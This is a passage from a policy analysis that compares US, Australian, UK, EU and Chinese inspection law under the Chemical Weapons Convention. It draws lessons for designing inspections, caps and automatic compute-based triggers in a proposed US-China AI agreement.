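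The cap on routine inspections is easier to defend. It covers plants that handle Schedule 3 chemicals and plants that make certain other organic chemicals. For those two groups together, the treaty sets a country's yearly maximum at three plus 5% of its declared sites, or 20 if that is lower. The formula reaches 20 at 340 sites:

3 + (0.05 × 340) = 20

Congress therefore copied the treaty's ceiling for countries with large chemical industries. It also matched the treaty's limit of two routine inspections per site each year by allowing a judge to issue a warrant only if the site has had no more than one that year. Both limits are only conditions the government must prove to get an administrative warrant, so the statute would not stop a company from consenting to a third inspection.

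### The critics and the Clinton administration

In *Still Rudderless* (1999), Amy Smithson called the American record under the treaty a "dreadful example". She ran a program on chemical and biological weapons at the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. Her list of harmful exemptions included the President's power, the sample rule and a rule on mixtures, but not the cap. Governments had informally agreed that plants need not declare mixtures containing less than 30% of a Schedule 3 chemical. Congress raised the figure to 80%, so fewer American plants had to make declarations and accept inspections. Smithson wrote that the chemical industry had not asked for any of these exemptions.

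Some Clinton administration officials defended the national security power as standard wording that would protect the country from frivolous requests, and others said no president would ever use it. Smithson answered that the treaty already deters frivolous requests. She also quoted Senator Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican, who thought that including a power nobody meant to use "merely opens the door" for other countries to do the same.

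More practically, officials suggested that the United States could donate a mobile laboratory developed by the Defense Department, so that inspectors could test samples without taking them abroad. Smithson doubted that other governments would approve it, since many had already insisted on simpler field instruments. They would also question an American test of an American sample, just as American officials would question a country suspected of cheating if it tested its own samples.

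In *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Has It Enhanced U.S. Security?* (2001), Jonathan Tucker, another chemical weapons specialist, considered the President's power to refuse inspections the most damaging exemption. He wrote that the United States could hardly complain if Iran refused an inspection on the same ground. He thought Congress was unlikely to repeal all the exemptions and suggested that President George W. Bush promise not to use this one while in office. The United States could then request an inspection elsewhere without inviting the other country to use the same excuse.

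The critics were right that two of the limits depart from the treaty. The damage is harder to measure because no country has ever requested a challenge inspection, so no president has had the opportunity to deny one.

### Which countries copied the exceptions

The best-documented case of other countries imitating the United States involves inspections of military sites. Smithson reports that American officials limited inspectors to tagging three munitions in each storage building, even where a building held two kinds of agent. They also refused to let inspectors weigh large containers of chemical agent, citing safety but privately conceding that the weights would not match the American declaration. Russia and South Korea later gave almost identical reasons for limiting tagging and sampling, and India resisted the use of weighing equipment.

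The evidence that anyone copied the statute is weaker. Tucker wrote that India and Russia had "initiated steps to duplicate" the exemptions, but he named no law. Smithson (2002) told a Senate subcommittee that Russian and Chinese officials had said privately that they would not hesitate to cite the American exemptions, but this was a threat rather than legislation. India's National Authority for the CWC says that the country's 2000 statute gives the whole treaty the force of law, which suggests that India did not copy the exemptions, though another section of the statute could still narrow that effect. None of this establishes that any country enacted its own version of section 6727 or the sample rule.

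American delay led to a clearer case of reciprocity. The United States did not declare its industrial plants until May 2000, three years late, so inspectors could not visit them and European companies received most of the inspections. In 1999, according to Tucker, European governments refused to accept any more until the United States complied. They did not need to pass a law to retaliate. Iran, which was also late, used the American delay to excuse its own.

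### Whether ratification required the exceptions

The defenders' best argument is that the Senate would not have approved the treaty without concessions. The treaty passed with only seven votes more than the required two-thirds. The sample rule began as condition 18 of the Senate's resolution, so President Clinton had to accept it to ratify the treaty.

The argument is weaker for the national security power, which became law only after ratification, though Tucker describes the implementing legislation as part of the administration's deal with Senate leaders. Defenders can fairly say that a treaty with exceptions was better for the United States than no treaty. But they have not shown that the Senate would have rejected a narrower power, such as one requiring the President to explain a denial to Congress and offer inspectors other evidence.

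### Australia, Britain and the European Union

American owners have unusually strong rights to resist inspection. *A Comparative Study of the Legal Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tanzman, Gualtieri and colleagues, 1993) surveyed the law of 18 other countries. Most did not require a judge's warrant for regulatory inspections of commercial property, and only a few would let a court stop an inspection to protect a trade secret.

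Under Australia's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994*, as it stood in 2014, a magistrate may issue a challenge inspection warrant after a minister declares the site. The magistrate must find that using the inspection powers is "reasonably necessary" to carry out the treaty's procedure, but nobody has to show that someone at the site has probably broken the law. The Act has a separate warrant for gathering evidence of a crime, which requires reasonable grounds to suspect that the evidence is there.

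That division is tidier than the American criminal-warrant rule, but Congress could not simply copy it, because "reasonably necessary" may not satisfy *Barlow's* if the site was not chosen under a neutral plan. Congress could, however, adopt another Australian provision, which lets an occupier ask officials to exclude the accusing country's observer from all or part of the site. An AI company could then ask officials to keep a Chinese observer away from its code while OPCW-style inspectors continued the inspection.

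The UK Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* (1996) lets a minister, rather than a judge, authorize entry, and police may use reasonable force to help. If a legal challenge would delay the inspection, courts must wait until the inspection is over to hear it. Anyone who wilfully obstructs the inspectors faces a fine. These rules would easily meet a 24-hour deadline, but in the United States they would face the same constitutional objections as the ban on injunctions in S. 610. They might also face legal objections in Europe. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights found that French officials had violated companies' rights by searching their offices without a judge's prior approval.

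The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the subject because it covers AI models directly, although Articles 91 and 92, which set out the European Commission's powers to obtain information and evaluate models, do not let officials enter a data center. Under Article 91, the Commission may demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the Union, it may evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

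Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code, request only strictly necessary data, and delete the data once it is no longer needed. The Commission may share confidential information with a foreign regulator only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. It would be sensible to add a similar condition to the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. But the Act largely exempts research and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and a forbidden training run would take place during that period.

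### China's grounds for refusal

A Chinese company would have much less power than an American one to refuse an inspection. Tanzman and colleagues list China among the countries where administrative inspections ordinarily require no warrant, and among those whose courts may not review a ratified treaty. Their survey is more than 30 years old, but the Chinese government's control over access has hardly weakened since. The government would be more likely than the company to obstruct an AI inspection.

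Several Chinese laws could support a refusal to allow inspection. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology as well as defense. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. An AI inspectorate might not count as such a body, but a cautious company would probably ask for approval anyway. The same law allows China to respond in kind when another country discriminates against it over data technology.

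According to Tanzman and colleagues' survey, treaties rank above ordinary statutes in China, so a ratified AI agreement might override the country's secrecy laws. This would help only if the agreement clearly said that China cannot refuse inspectors entry on grounds of secrecy, because Chinese officials decide what counts as a state secret.

China has previously allowed foreign inspections that it had resisted on secrecy grounds. For years it cited state secrets to keep American regators from inspecting the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020, Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. The two countries reached an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors then examined papers in Hong Kong and reported complete access. However, audit papers are less sensitive than training code, and the threat worked because the companies wanted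 to keep access to American investors.

### What the exceptions would do to a US-China agreement

Under the draft agreement, either government could already block a challenge inspection, because the Council acts by consensus. A provision copied from section 6727 would matter more for routine visits and continuous monitoring, which the draft makes compulsory at declared sites.

| American limit, if copied for AI | How China could use the same limit | Possible safeguard |
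|---|---|---|
| The President may deny an inspection | Deny entry to any cluster it links to defense | Chips at the site stay off until inspectors can confirm their use |
| Samples may not leave the country | Keep saved models and logs in China and test them there | A jointly guarded testing center in each country |
| Routine inspections are capped | Spread its chips over many sites, so that inspectors see few of them | Set the cap by computing capacity instead of by number of visits |

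Keeping the chips off, as the draft already provides, is the most useful of these safeguards. Either president could still protect a military secret, but only by giving up use of the chips, which would discourage casual refusals.

The cap could also affect countries unequally. If one country declared 1,000 sites and another 200, the CWC formula would allow 20 inspections in the first, covering 2% of its sites, and 13 in the second, covering 6.5%.

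Each country could partly make up for refused inspections by watching from outside. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examined 33 arms-control treaties and found ten clauses that bar interference with the other side's satellites and similar surveillance. All ten were in bilateral treaties, so a US-China agreement could follow well-established practice by including one. But satellites would reveal much less about AI than they did about missile silos.

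### Inspections that begin without an accusation

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger a challenge inspection. A monitoring network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns, and readings volunteered by companies. They argue that countries are unwilling to accuse a violator that has a powerful ally, so inspections should not depend on an accusation.

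Tucker suggested two other reasons for such reluctance in discussing American claims that Iran was making chemical weapons. The United States may not have wanted to reveal its intelligence, or may have feared that Iran would demand an inspection in return. An automatic trigger would help with both, since it would not rely on secret sources and nobody would have to request an inspection. In her 2002 testimony, Smithson likewise wanted challenge inspections to be "as automatic and as distanced as possible from politics".

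An alarm would also be easier to defend in an American court than an accusation. If a published formula applied equally to every registered data center, the government could argue that it was a neutral standard under *Barlow's*. For a criminal warrant, much would depend on how often the alarm was wrong. Suppose that there are 1,000 declared data centers and that two carry out forbidden training in a given month. The alarm catches 96% of violations but also flags 1% of the honest sites:

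- Correct alarms: 2 × 0.96 = 1.92
- False alarms: 998 × 0.01 = 9.98
- Chance that an alarm is correct: 1.92 ÷ 11.90 ≈ 16%

A judge might well find 16% too low for probable cause. Inspecting after every alarm, at almost 12 alarms a month, would also use up the draft's 20 challenge inspections before the end of the second month. Adding a second check with the same detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would raise the 16% to about 79% and cut the alarms to roughly 28 a year, provided the two checks' errors were independent.

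Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the triggers for inspections to later work. They base their proposal partly on the organization for the nuclear test-ban treaty, which has a monitoring network of 337 facilities. But under that treaty, which is not yet in force, a detection by the network does not automatically start an inspection. A country must request one, and 30 of the 51 members of the organization's council must agree. The proposal would therefore require governments to give up more control over AI inspections than they agreed to give up over nuclear test inspections.

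Even with an automatic trigger, inspectors would still need consent or a warrant, and a president with a power like the one in section 6727 could still refuse entry. The trigger would work best in stages. After an alarm, the company might first have to explain its job logs, with a chance to object before a judge, as *Patel* requires. Inspectors would ask to enter only if the explanation was inadequate or a separate sensor confirmed the alarm.
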